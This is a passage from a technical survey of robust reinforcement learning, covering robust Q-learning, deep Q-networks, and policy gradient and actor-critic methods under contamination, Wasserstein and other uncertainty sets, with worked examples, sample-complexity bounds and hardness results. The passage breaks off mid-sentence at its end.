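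3. It averages the recent values of $\nu$ to get a steadier threshold $\bar\eta$, and moves $\phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$ towards the target $r + \gamma\big[\min(\hat V(s'),\bar\eta) - \sigma(\bar\eta - \min_x \hat V(x))\big]$.
4. At the end of the round, the new $\theta$ replaces the frozen copy.

If each pair had its own threshold, the second step would converge to the threshold that the next state's value exceeds with probability $\sigma$. Jiao and Li find this threshold by bisection. The agent still searches all states and actions for the lowest value, but only once per round. With $\gamma = 0.99$, about 1,000 rounds are enough to reduce the error caused by the starting values to 1.

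The theorem concerns the policy that takes the action with the highest learned Q-value in each state. Take the largest gap, over all states and actions, between this policy's robust Q-value and the best possible one. On average over training runs, the gap is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathcal{E}_Q + \frac{2\sqrt6\,\gamma^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\mu}\,\mathcal{E}_\eta$$

after a number of transitions of order $1/\varepsilon^4$, leaving out logarithms and other constants. More data reduce only $\varepsilon$. The error $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is the most that the agent can lose by fitting an exact robust update with its features, and $\mathcal{E}_\eta$ is the corresponding loss from approximating the thresholds. The number $\mu$ is small if the training data hardly distinguish some of the features.

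Halving $\varepsilon$ takes 16 times as many transitions, compared with four times for most of the tabular methods. This is because a steeper ramp is closer to the true formula but makes the threshold harder to learn, and the best compromise leaves an error that shrinks like $K^{-1/4}$.

The remaining errors are multiplied by large factors. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is 19,800. Values range from $-100$ to 100, so even a fitting error of 0.01 allows a loss of 198, almost the whole range. The factor for the thresholds is about $48{,}000/\mu$. Because Mandal and colleagues scale the features to length 1 or less, $\mu$ is at most 1 divided by the number of features. With 50 features, this factor is at least 2.4 million.

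The errors that these terms allow do occur in the charger example. If the frozen weight starts at $-1$, the weight is near $-1.089$ after the first round and near $-1.186$ after the second. Freezing slows this drift but doesn't stop it. Clipping eventually stops it when the two values are about $-90$ and $-100$, although both should be zero. The theorem permits this because $\mathcal{E}_Q$ is about 9 in this example. If the robot had a separate feature for each distance, $\mathcal{E}_Q$ would be zero and the values would converge to the correct ones.

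### Continuous states and several simulators

Rounding sensor readings is often undesirable, and with continuous readings no agent can search all states for the lowest value. Li and colleagues avoid the search by changing the uncertainty set. The designer supplies $K$ simulators, and in each state the adversary chooses one mixture of them that applies to all actions, which makes the set s-rectangular. For a robot with an unknown load, the simulators could model loads of 1, 3 and 5 kilograms. Because the mixture can differ between states, the adversary can still make the load heavy when the robot needs to brake and light in a side wind.

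This design also removes the mismatch between data and values. To evaluate a policy, the method starts with a rule for mixing the simulators and generates transitions from that mixture. It then estimates the value of each simulator to the agent in each state and shifts the mixture towards those with low values. Each estimate uses data from the mixture it describes, so ordinary temporal-difference learning with linear features works. The method calculates a state's mixture only when the agent reaches that state, so its memory use doesn't depend on the number of states.

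Li and colleagues prove that evaluating a policy or finding a nearly optimal one to within an error $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ transitions. No method can improve on this order. The guarantee holds with high probability and does not restrict the discount factor $\gamma$ or the size of the uncertainty set. But the evaluation theorem applies only when $\varepsilon$ is at least $4/(1-\gamma)$ times the bias of the value estimates, which is 400 times the bias when $\gamma = 0.99$. This bias includes any error that arises because the features cannot represent the values exactly.

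The method also requires more than the others in this section, because the agent must be able to sample from every simulator, not just from a nominal model. If a parameter such as wind speed varies continuously, the designer can draw $K$ random values of it. Under smoothness conditions, this approximates the full problem with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$.

### Deep Q-networks with robust targets

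A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the weighted sum of features with a neural network that learns its own features. It trains on stored transitions and, like the method of Mandal and colleagues, computes its targets from a frozen copy. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a DQN with the contamination target, for comparison with another method. This version takes the worst value from a buffer of action values stored during training, so it can miss a bad state that training never reaches. If the radius $R$ is the same everywhere, even the exact target would lead to the same policy as an ordinary DQN with discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$.

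Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, use a set based on the Sinkhorn distance, a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance. For each stored transition to $s'$, the agent draws candidate next states $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from a distribution that the designer chooses. The target is

$$\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\sigma - \lambda\kappa\log\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \exp\Big(-\frac{F(y_j)}{\lambda\kappa} - \frac{\|s'-y_j\|}{\kappa}\Big)\Big\},$$

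where $F(y) = r(s,a,y) + \gamma\max_b Q(y,b)$ and $\kappa$ sets the amount of smoothing. Candidates count most if they are close to the observed next state and have a low value. The agent has to be able to calculate the reward for each candidate, which an ordinary DQN never does. The designer's distribution also limits the adversary, since an outcome that it excludes cannot be part of the worst case.

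The single observed next state again makes the target too high on average, because the network's target uses the best $\lambda$ for each transition separately, while the correct formula uses one $\lambda$ for all possible next states of a state-action pair. More candidates don't generally remove this bias. Lu and colleagues estimated the bias in a trading task based on the S&P 500 and found it small compared with the reduction in value due to the adversary.

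Lu and colleagues prove that exact robust updates converge on continuous states and that, for a bounded state space, some neural network comes as close as desired to the robust Q-function. Neither result guarantees that training will find that network. If every round of training has an error of at most $e$ in all states and actions, the final error is at most about $e/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of 0.1 per round could grow to 10 with $\gamma = 0.99$. Lu and colleagues state that they have not established such a limit for their algorithm. A low training loss would not establish it either, because the loss is an average over stored transitions, and the network may be badly wrong in states that only the adversary would reach.

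## Robust policy gradient and actor-critic methods

A deep Q-network has to find the action with the highest value, both to act and to compute its targets. With four actions, it only has to compare four values. A robot arm with six motors and ten torque levels per motor has a million actions, and if the torques are continuous, computing each target requires solving an optimisation problem. Policy gradient methods avoid this search. For the arm, the policy network takes in the state and outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution for each motor, twelve numbers in all, and the agent draws its torques from these distributions.

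Policy gradient methods help in robust problems because they can learn a randomised policy, which an agent may need when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. A small change in the policy's weights also changes the agent's behaviour only slightly, whereas a small change in a Q-value can change which action looks best.

### Kinks in the robust objective

If the transition probabilities are fixed, a policy's expected reward is a smooth function of its parameters. The robust value is the minimum of such functions, one for each model in the uncertainty set, and it has a kink wherever a different model becomes the worst. At a kink, the slope depends on which way the parameters move, so there is no single gradient. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) proves that with finitely many states,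 actions and steps, the robust objective for a Wasserstein set is the minimum of finitely many smooth functions.

Where the worst-case return is differentiable, its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient in the worst-case model, with that model held fixed. The worst-case model may change with the policy, but it already minimises the return, so a slight shift in it has no first-order effect. As before, the agent has no data from that model to estimate this gradient.

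### The gradient for contamination sets

In a contamination set, the worst-case model is the nominal model with occasional jumps to the worst state. Wang and Zou (2022) use this structure in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* to build the robust gradient from nominal-model data alone.

Let $\gamma' = \gamma(1-R)$, and let $V_{\gamma'}$ be the policy's ordinary value function in the nominal model with discount factor $\gamma'$. The substitution used earlier for the optimal Q-function also works for any fixed policy: its robust value is $V_{\gamma'}(s)$ plus the constant $\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\min_x V_{\gamma'}(x)$. If $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, the objective is therefore

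$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[V_{\gamma'}(s)\big] + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\min_x V_{\gamma'}(x).$$

Both terms are ordinary returns, one from the usual starting states and one from the worst starting state $x_\theta$. Wherever the worst state is unique, the gradient is

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[g(s)\big] + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\,g(x_\theta), \qquad g(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma'}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim d_s}\Big[\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s')\,Q(s',a)\Big].$$

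Here $d_s$ is the distribution of the final state of a rollout that starts in $s$ and stops with probability $1-\gamma'$ before each step. The Q-function can be either the robust one or the nominal one with discount factor $\gamma'$, because the two differ by a constant, which cancels since action probabilities sum to 1. The nominal Q-function with the full discount factor $\gamma$ generally gives the wrong gradient. Wang and Zou find a mistake of this kind in a method that Russel and colleagues published in 2020.

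With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$, the factor $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$ is 9.9, so the worst starting state counts almost ten times as much as all the usual starting states combined.

### A check with two states

Suppose the nominal model has two states and the agent never leaves the one it starts in. Action A earns 1 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and action B does the reverse. The agent cannot distinguish the states, so its policy has a single parameter, the probability $\theta$ of taking action A. The agent starts in state 1, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 0.2$. Then $\gamma' = 0.72$, and the factor multiplying the worst-state term is 1.8.

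The ordinary values with discount factor 0.72 are $\theta/0.28$ in state 1 and $(1-\theta)/0.28$ in state 2. If $\theta$ is above ½, state 2 is the worse one, and the gradient is

$$\frac{1}{0.28} - 1.8\cdot\frac{1}{0.28} \approx 3.57 - 6.43 = -2.86.$$

If $\theta$ is below ½, state 1 is both the usual and the worst starting state, and the gradient is $3.57 + 6.43 = 10$.

In the worst-case model for $\theta$ above ½, the adversary moves the agent to state 2 with probability 0.2 per step and keeps it there. The discounted number of steps in state 1 is $1/(1-0.9\cdot 0.8) \approx 3.57$, which leaves $10 - 3.57 = 6.43$ for state 2. Raising $\theta$ gains reward in state 1 and loses it in state 2, so the slope is again $3.57 - 6.43 = -2.86$.

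The best policy therefore lies at the kink, $\theta = ½$, where the robust value is 5. Ordinary policy gradient with the shorter discount factor would raise $\theta$ to 1, and the robust value would fall to 3.57. The earlier result that a uniform contamination radius only shortens the discount does not apply here, because it assumes that the policy can choose freely in every state. If the agent could tell the two states apart, both methods would learn the correct action in each, with a robust value of 10. When states share parameters, as in a neural network, the adversary's term can change which policy is best.

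The example also shows why kinks slow learning. With a step size of 0.01, the agent moves up by 0.1 from any point below ½ and down by about 0.03 from any point above it. The slope does not flatten near the best policy, so the agent keeps overshooting unless its step size shrinks.

### The robust actor-critic

An actor-critic method trains a value estimate, the critic, alongside the policy, the actor. Wang and Zou repeat the following steps, given here in terms of rewards:

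1. The critic follows the current policy in the nominal model. After each transition from $(s,a)$ to $(s',a')$, it computes the surprise $\delta = r + \gamma(1-R)Q(s',a') + \gamma R \min_x V(x) - Q(s,a)$, where $V(x)$ is the average of $Q(x,\cdot)$ under the policy. It then moves $Q(s,a)$ in the direction of $\delta$.
2. The actor draws a random rollout length, stopping with probability $1-\gamma'$ before each step. It starts a rollout from one of the usual starting states and computes $\frac{1}{1-\gamma'}\sum_a \nabla\pi_\theta(a \mid s)Q(s,a)$ at the final state.
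3. It starts another rollout of the same length from the state with the lowest estimated value, makes the same calculation and multiplies the result by $\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$.
4. After $M$ such pairs of rollouts, it averages the sums and moves $\theta$ in that direction. If the parameters are probabilities, it projects them back to valid ones.

With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes an integral, which the agent can estimate by sampling. The rollouts are short, about eight steps on average for $\gamma = 0.99$ and $R = 0.1$.

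The simulator has to be able to start in the state to which the critic assigns the lowest value, even if the agent would never reach it from the usual starting states. In the two-state example, the agent never enters state 2 by itself, so without such restarts the actor's updates would use only the part of the gradient that pushes $\theta$ towards 1. As in the value-based methods, the critic also needs data from the lowest-value state and has to search all states to find it.

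### Smoothing the worst state

Wang and Zou prove that with exact gradients and suitably shrinking steps, the plain method converges to the best robust policy. They give no rate for it, because the kinks make one hard to prove. For a rate, they replace the minimum over states with the log-sum-exp from the section on approximate values. The gradient then contains a weighted average over all starting states in place of a single worst state:

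$$\nabla J_\varrho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[g(s)\big] + \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}\sum_x w_x\,g(x), \qquad w_x = \frac{e^{-\varrho V(x)}}{\sum_y e^{-\varrho V(y)}}.$$

Here $V$ and the Q-function in $g$ are the smoothed versions. As $\varrho$ grows, the weight concentrates on the worst state. In the two-state example with $\varrho = 1$, the smoothed objective peaks at $\theta \approx 0.68$, where the true robust value is about 4.5. With $\varrho = 10$, the peak moves to about 0.52, where the true robust value is 4.95.

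Better accuracy therefore needs a larger $\varrho$, but this makes the objective bend more sharply and forces the agent to take smaller steps. For an error of order $\varepsilon$, the theorem sets

$$\varrho = \frac{2\gamma R\log S}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}.$$

Ordinary policy gradient takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ steps in a comparable analysis. The sharper curvature of the robust objective multiplies this by $1/\varepsilon$, giving $\varepsilon^{-3}$, so halving the error takes eight times as many steps.

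The constants are large. With 1,000 equally likely starting states, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, the step count is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ times a constant that measures how sharply the objective bends. The theorem also covers only the best policy encountered during training, which may not be the last one, so the agent would have to evaluate the policies to identify it.

### From exact gradients to samples

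The count of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ assumes that the agent knows every gradient exactly. When it has to learn from transitions, each policy update needs about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ rollouts and a critic with an error of order $\varepsilon^2$. Such a critic takes $\varepsilon^{-4}$ transitions to train, so the total is

$$\varepsilon^{-3}\,(\varepsilon^{-2} + \varepsilon^{-4}) \approx \varepsilon^{-7}.$$

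Halving the error takes 128 times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes ten million times as much. Tabular Q-learning for the same set needs four times the data to halve the error of its table, so it has the better guarantee for small problems.

The gradient formula holds for any policy that changes smoothly with its parameters and has bounded gradients, including suitable neural networks. However, convergence to the best policy and the bounds of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ steps and $\varepsilon^{-7}$ samples hold only for a tabular policy, which stores a separate probability for each action in each state, and only if the starting distribution used in training gives every state a positive probability. These results also depend on subgradient dominance, and Kitamura and colleagues give counterexamples to this property in some robust problems. Wang and Zou's convergence proof for the critic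 also covers only the tabular case.

### The Garnet experiments

Wang and Zou compared robust policy gradient with ordinary policy gradient on the Taxi task from OpenAI Gym and on two Garnet problems, which are Markov decision processes with randomly generated transition probabilities. One Garnet problem had 12 states and 6 actions, and the other had 20 states and 10 actions. They estimated the robust value of each policy during training by running the robust critic 30 times with 200 samples each. For $R = 0$ the two methods performed the same, and for larger $R$ the robust method did much better. In the smallest problem, smoothing with $\varrho = 1$ gave poor results, and larger values of $\varrho$ gave results close to those of the unsmoothed method.

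They tested the full actor-critic on a problem with 30 states and 20 actions. The policy network had 15 hidden neurons, and the critic network had 20. The robust version again reached a higher worst-case reward than the ordinary one. On Taxi, it also beat an agent trained against a learned adversary that could choose the next state with probability $R$.

However, the adversary cannot lower the best policy's return in the Garnet problems. The agent receives a reward of 1 for taking the first action in the first state or the second action in any other state, and 0 otherwise. A policy that always takes the rewarded action receives 1 at every step wherever the adversary sends it, so the same policy is best for every radius. A non-robust tabular agent would eventually learn it too. The gap between the curves can therefore come from learning speed, noise or the limits of a small network, but not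 from a trade-off between normal and worst-case performance. The estimates are also rough, since 200 samples amount to one per state-action pair in the problem with 20 states.

### Natural and mirror updates

In a plain policy gradient, the push in each state is proportional to how often the agent visits it. A state that takes up 0.1% of the steps gets a push 1,000 times weaker than its Q-values alone would give. Mirror ascent removes this factor by giving each state its own small optimisation problem:

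$$\pi_{k+1}(\cdot \mid s) = \arg\max_p\Big\{\zeta\sum_a p(a)\,Q^{\pi_k}(s,a) - D\big(p,\pi_k(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big\}.$$

$D$ penalises large changes in the policy, and $\zeta$ sets the step size. Only the Q-values in the update have to be robust. Suppose two actions have probability ½ each and Q-values of 2 and 1. With $\zeta = 1$ and the squared distance as the penalty, the better action's probability rises to 0.75. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the penalty, it rises to 0.73, because the update multiplies each probability by $e^{\zeta Q}$ and rescales them to sum to 1. For softmax policies, this second update is the natural policy gradient.

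Zhou and colleagues developed a robust natural actor-critic for large problems in 2023. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) write in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* that it learns from nominal transitions and has finite-time guarantees for linear and more general function approximation. The guarantees cover only two special types of uncertainty set, one based on double sampling and one on integral probability metrics, so they do not apply to chi-square or KL sets.

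*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* instead alternates between the two players, approximately computing the worst-case model for the current policy and then updating the policy with an ordinary gradient step in that model. The method applies to rectangular uncertainty sets in general, but it has to search over models, which a model-free agent doesn't store. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses a similar double loop for continuous-time systems. It proves sample complexities of order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for the last policy and $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for the average regret, in the limit of very short time steps.

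### Average reward with ε⁻² samples

*Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* combines mirror ascent with a critic estimated from samples, for agents that maximise the average reward per step. It covers contamination, total variation and Wasserstein uncertainty sets. The abstract gives a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, but the detailed analysis gives $\varepsilon^{-2}$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times the data.

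The saving comes partly from making fewer policy updates. The step size $\zeta$ grows by a constant factor with each update, so the number of updates grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for Wang and Zou. The rest comes from the critic, which needs an accuracy of only $\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon^2$. For total variation and Wasserstein sets, the critic corrects the bias of small batches with the capped multilevel method described earlier.

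The main assumption is that under every policy and every model in the uncertainty set, the agent can get from any state to any other, without being locked into a fixed cycle. This rules out tasks in which a machine stays broken once it fails. It also limits the radius of the uncertainty set. If repairs succeed with probability 0.1, a total variation adversary with a radius of 0.1 or more can make them impossible, which violates the assumption.

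The count also depends on a hidden constant $M$. This is the largest possible ratio of the long-run share of steps that the best policy spends in a state to the share that another policy spends there, each under some model in the set. The step size grows by a factor of $1/(1-1/M)$, which suggests that about $M\log(1/\varepsilon)$ updates are needed. With $M = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 460. But if some policy hardly ever visits an important state, $M$ can be in the millions. The critic also needs a simulator that provides next states for every state and action. The only experiments are on a control loop with three states and a ride-hailing problem with five zones.

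### Policy gradient for Wasserstein sets

For Wasserstein sets, the adversary moves each possible next state $X$ to a nearby worse one, $y^*(X)$. Hafsi and colleagues derive the gradient for a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last. If $G_t(x,a)$ is the robust Q-value at step $t$, then

$$\nabla V_t(x) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[G_t(x,a)\,\nabla\log\pi_t(a \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{X\sim p}\big[\nabla V_{t+1}\big(y^*(X)\big)\big]\Big].$$

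The agent draws each next state $X$ from the nominal model but evaluates the later gradient at $y^*(X)$, the state to which the adversary would move $X$. For a drone, $X$ might be the position in still air and $y^*(X)$ the position after the worst gust.

The formula requires a unique worst-case choice, continuous rewards and transitions, and bounded state and action spaces. Where several choices are equally bad, only one-sided slopes exist. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Hafsi and colleagues therefore propose an exact scheme that looks for a direction in which the reward rises under all nearly worst models. In the two-state example, the slopes at $\theta = ½$ are 10 and −2.86, so no such direction exists and the scheme stops there instead of jumping back and forth. The scheme never lowers the robust value, and it approaches points that no small step improves. These points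 are not guaranteed to be the best policies, and the scheme requires the nominal model.

The sampled actor-critic has no convergence proof. It draws several next states for each state and action, which again requires a simulator. Besides the usual critic, it trains a second network to predict $\nabla V_t$. This network has one output per policy parameter, so a policy with 10,000 weights requires 10,000 outputs.

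One experiment is a betting game. The state is the number of heads in the last ten coin flips, and the agent bets that the next number will be higher or lower, or abstains. It gains 1 for a correct bet and loses 1 for a wrong one, with ties counted as wrong. The ordinary agent bets in every state except 5. With a Wasserstein radius of 1, the robust agent bets only at 0, 1, 9 and 10. At 2 heads, a bet on "higher" against a fair coin loses with probability 0.05, but the adversary can raise this to about 0.53. At 1 head, the adversary can raise the probability of losing to only about 0.40, so the bet is worthwhile in the last round. With a radius of 2, the robust agent never bets.

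In simulations of 100,000 rounds, the robust agents earned less than the ordinary agent when the coin's bias matched the model, and more when the bias was far from the model's. The learned policies match those from earlier work. However, the agent's bets do not affect the coin, so the game does not test whether the method plans well over several steps.

### A diffusion-based actor-critic

Huang and colleagues handle continuous states and actions with total variation, Wasserstein, chi-square and KL uncertainty sets. Their agent is only partly model-free, because it first fits a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise, to recorded transitions. The agent draws next states from this model for the worst-case calculation throughout training. A second diffusion model acts as the policy. Each round, the agent trains this policy to favour actions in proportion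 to $e^{Q/\lambda}$, much like the natural update above. The agent also takes a uniformly random action with a small probability to keep exploring.

Unlike in ordinary regression, the critic's targets contain its own estimates. Minimising the squared gap to noisy targets could therefore favour values that reduce the error only by making the targets less noisy. To cancel the noise, the method subtracts the squared error of an auxiliary network trained on the same targets.

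For the last policy's robust return, Huang and colleagues prove an error bound of order

$$n^{-2/[(d+2)(d+3)]},$$

where $n$ is the number of fresh transitions per round and $d$ the combined dimension of states and actions. With one state dimension and one action dimension, halving the bound takes about 1,000 times as many transitions per round. With six sensors and two motors, it takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ times as many.

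The number of recorded transitions has to grow like a power of $n$ for total variation, Wasserstein and chi-square sets, and like $\exp(n^{1/(d+2)})$ for KL sets, which is about $10^{43}$ for $d = 2$ and $n = 10^8$.

The assumptions are also strong. The reward function must be known, and the recorded transitions must be independent and cover every state and action the learned policies visit. From every state and action, the next state must have a smooth probability density that stays above a fixed positive level everywhere. For example, a delivery robot would have to be able to reach any point in the building in one step, even in the nominal model. The paper contains no experiments.

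## When policy gradient finds the best policy and when it gets stuck

Policy gradient methods change a policy in small steps, so they can stop at any policy that no small step improves. Wang and Zou's proof for contamination sets relies on subgradient dominance, a property under which every such policy is close to the best one. Several papers claimed that robust problems have this property for every compact uncertainty set. In a paper from April 2026, revised in October, Kitamura and colleagues showed that this claim is false.

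### What dominance requires

Take a tabular policy with robust value $J(\pi)$. Away from the kinks, its only subgradient is the ordinary gradient. At a kink, several models are equally bad, and the set $\partial J(\pi)$ of subgradients contains the gradients of all of them and every weighted average of these gradients. $J$ is subgradient-dominant if there is a constant $D$ such that, for every policy $\pi$,

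$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \le D\,\min_{g\in\partial J(\pi)}\,\max_{\pi'}\,\sum_{s,a}\big(\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,g(s,a).$$

The left side is the distance to the best robust value. The right side is $D$ times the largest gain from any change of policy, as estimated from the slope. If that estimated gain is zero, the policy must be optimal.

Ordinary Markov decision processes have this property when every state can be a starting state. Write $d^{\pi}(s)$ for the share of discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$. The gap between two policies is then

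$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d^{\pi'}(s)\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\big[Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s)\big].$$

The gain predicted by the slope is the sum of the same bracketed improvements, but weighted by $d^{\pi}(s)$, how often the current policy visits $s$. The two sums therefore differ only as much as the visits do. Because a policy starts in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s)$, it spends at least a share $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$ of its time there. This gives $D = 1/\big((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)\big)$.

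Without such starts, an agent can get stuck even in an ordinary problem. Suppose a door leads to a room with two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The agent never opens the door and would pull the wrong lever if it did. Changing either behavior alone earns no reward, so the agent keeps both. If some training episodes start inside the room, the agent learns the right lever there and then has a reason to open the door. This is why Wang and Zou's theorem allows the starting distribution in training to differ from the one in use.

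The constant $D$ can be large. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 100,000. A predicted gain of 0.001 then still allows a gap of 100, which is the full range of possible values when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

### Why separate choices keep the property

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, one worst-case model gives the lowest Q-value for all states and actions at once. Kitamura and colleagues call its Q-function the robust action-value function. Suppose an action is better than the current policy under this function. If every state can be a starting state, each state has the same value in all worst-case models, and none of them gives the action a Q-value below its robust one. The action is therefore an improvement in every worst-case model, and so in every average of them.

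Contamination sets are one example. Wang and Zou's constant for them is $1/\big((1-\gamma)\min_s\mu(s)\big)$, the same as for an ordinary problem, whatever the radius.

### Two mistaken proofs

*Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee*, by Wang, Ho and Petrik, claimed gradient dominance for general compact uncertainty sets. According to Kitamura and colleagues, its proof bounds the distance to the optimum, which is never negative, by a quantity that is never positive, so the inequality can hold only if the policy is already optimal.

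Kitamura and co-authors made a different mistake in a 2025 paper. They replaced the gradients of individual worst-case models with weighted averages and assumed that the smallest implied gain would stay the same. But if one model's slope is 1 and another's is −1, each slope implies a gain in some direction, while their average is zero and implies none. An erratum had acknowledged the errors in both proofs but left open whether the claim was true.

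*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) derives an approximate version of the inequality at policies where the objective is differentiable and extends it to other policies by taking limits. The inequality holds wherever the worst-case model is unique, because the argument for ordinary problems applies to that one model. The problem arises only at policies where the objective is not differentiable.

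### A trap with three states

The counterexample has states 1 and 2, a penalty state, and two actions, A and B. Leaving the penalty state gives a reward of −1, and all other rewards are zero. The adversary chooses one of two deterministic models and keeps it permanently. The table shows where each action leads.

| State | Model 1: A | Model 1: B | Model 2: A | Model 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | penalty | 2 | 1 |
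| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | penalty |
| penalty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent starts in states 1 and 2 with probability 0.45 each and in the penalty state with probability 0.1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. If it always takes A, it never enters the penalty state after the start, and its value is −0.1, the best possible. If it always takes B, then under model 1 an agent that starts in state 1 passes through the penalty state once and then stays in state 2. The value is $-(0.45\cdot 0.9 + 0.1) = -0.505$, and by symmetry the same under model 2. Kitamura and colleagues state these results as costs of 0.1 and 0.505.

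| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | −0.505 | −0.505 | −0.505 |
| A | B | −0.1 | −3.21 | −3.21 |
| B | A | −3.21 | −0.1 | −3.21 |
| A | A | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If the agent starts with B in both states, switching to A in state 1 improves its value under model 1, and switching to A in state 2 improves its value under model 2. But either switch alone greatly lowers the value under the other model, where the agent then passes through the penalty state every third step. Switching gradually in both states doesn't help either, since an agent that takes A half the time in each state has a robust value of about −1.94.

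Small steps have the same problem. If the agent raises the probability of A in state 1 by a small amount $x$, its value rises by about $0.04x$ in model 1 and falls by about $7.3x$ in model 2. In state 2, the two models are swapped. Every small change away from B lowers the worse of the two values, so always taking B is a strict local maximum of the robust value (a strict local minimum of the cost). No change of policy gives a gain under the equal average of the two gradients, but the distance to the best policy is 0.405, so no constant $D$ can satisfy the inequality.

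Kitamura and colleagues also prove that if gradient ascent starts at the bad policy with a small enough step size $\eta$, its action probabilities never move more than $3\eta$ away. One step towards A in state 1 makes model 2 the worst case. The next step undoes that change and moves slightly towards A in state 2, which makes model 1 the worst case. Just off the kink, the slope still indicates a gain of about 0.04, so a gradient that stays above zero does not show that the policy is improving.

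A few months earlier, *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Li, 2025) had given another two-model example in which policy gradient can get stuck. The problem has three stages, and the agent first chooses the probability $p$ of taking one action. If its second choice is optimal, the robust value is the larger of $-p$ and $2p-1$, which falls from 0 at $p=0$ to −⅓ at $p=⅓$ and then rises to 1 at $p=1$. Policy gradient that starts near $p=0$ therefore moves toward $p=0$ and never reaches the better policy at $p=1$.

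### Why exact slopes are not enough

A policy's worst-case value is easy to compute when the set contains only a few models. We can solve one system of linear equations per model and take the lowest value, and the gradient in that model is a valid subgradient. Older hardness results concerned problems in which even this evaluation is hard. The papers on policy gradient seemed to avoid those results by assuming that the subgradient was available.

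Kitamura and colleagues prove that the search itself is hard. For any fixed discount factor, it is NP-hard to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value for a finite set of models if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma^3}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ this threshold is about 48.5, almost half the range of possible values.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause. A clause is a condition such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The uncertainty set has one model for each clause. In that model, the agent arrives in a state that represents the clause, picks one of its three variables and moves to that variable's state, where it chooses "true" or "false". A choice that fits the clause has zero cost, and a wrong one has a cost of 1 per step forever. The variable's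 state is the same for all clauses, so a memoryless policy has to give each variable one answer. If some assignment satisfies every clause, the agent can avoid all costs. If none does, every memoryless policy fails at least half the time under some model.

If gradient ascent reliably found a nearly optimal policy in a polynomial number of steps, it would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would mean P = NP. Memory would remove the difficulty in these problems, because an agent that remembered which clause state it had passed through could always give the answer that fits.

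Finding the exact optimum is hard even with only two models. Li encodes a list of whole numbers so that the agent's action determines whether each number adds a penalty mainly in one model or mainly in the other. Minimizing the larger total penalty then reveals whether the list can be split into two parts with equal sums, which is another NP-hard problem.

The problem can become hard again, even with (s,a)-rectangular transitions, if the agent must satisfy several safety constraints. The adversary then also picks which constraint to test, and that choice applies in all states. Kitamura and colleagues prove that deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard.

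### Two conditions that restore the guarantee

Dominance holds, with the same constant $D$ as in an ordinary problem, if every state can be a starting state and at least one of these conditions is true for every policy:

- The worst-case transition model is unique.
- A robust action-value function exists.

Neither condition implies the other. The condition on action values covers (s,a)-rectangular sets and r-rectangular sets, in which a few shared factors generate all transitions. This result is new for r-rectangular sets.

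The uniqueness condition covers problems in which only the rewards are uncertain, because there is then just one transition model. The adversary may link the rewards of different states in any way. A policy's expected reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state, and the achievable frequencies form a convex set. The worst-case reward is therefore a concave function of these frequencies, so every local maximum is a global maximum. For a finite list of possible reward functions, Grand-Clément shows that a linear program finds the best policy directly.

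For a finite list of transition models, though, assuming that every policy has a unique worst case doesn't help. Li proves that the same model must then be the worst case for every policy, so the designer could drop the others and solve an ordinary problem. If the worst model changed from one policy to another, some policy between them would have to have models tied for worst.

Under either condition, Kitamura and colleagues show that gradient ascent with exact subgradients comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value after a number of steps of order

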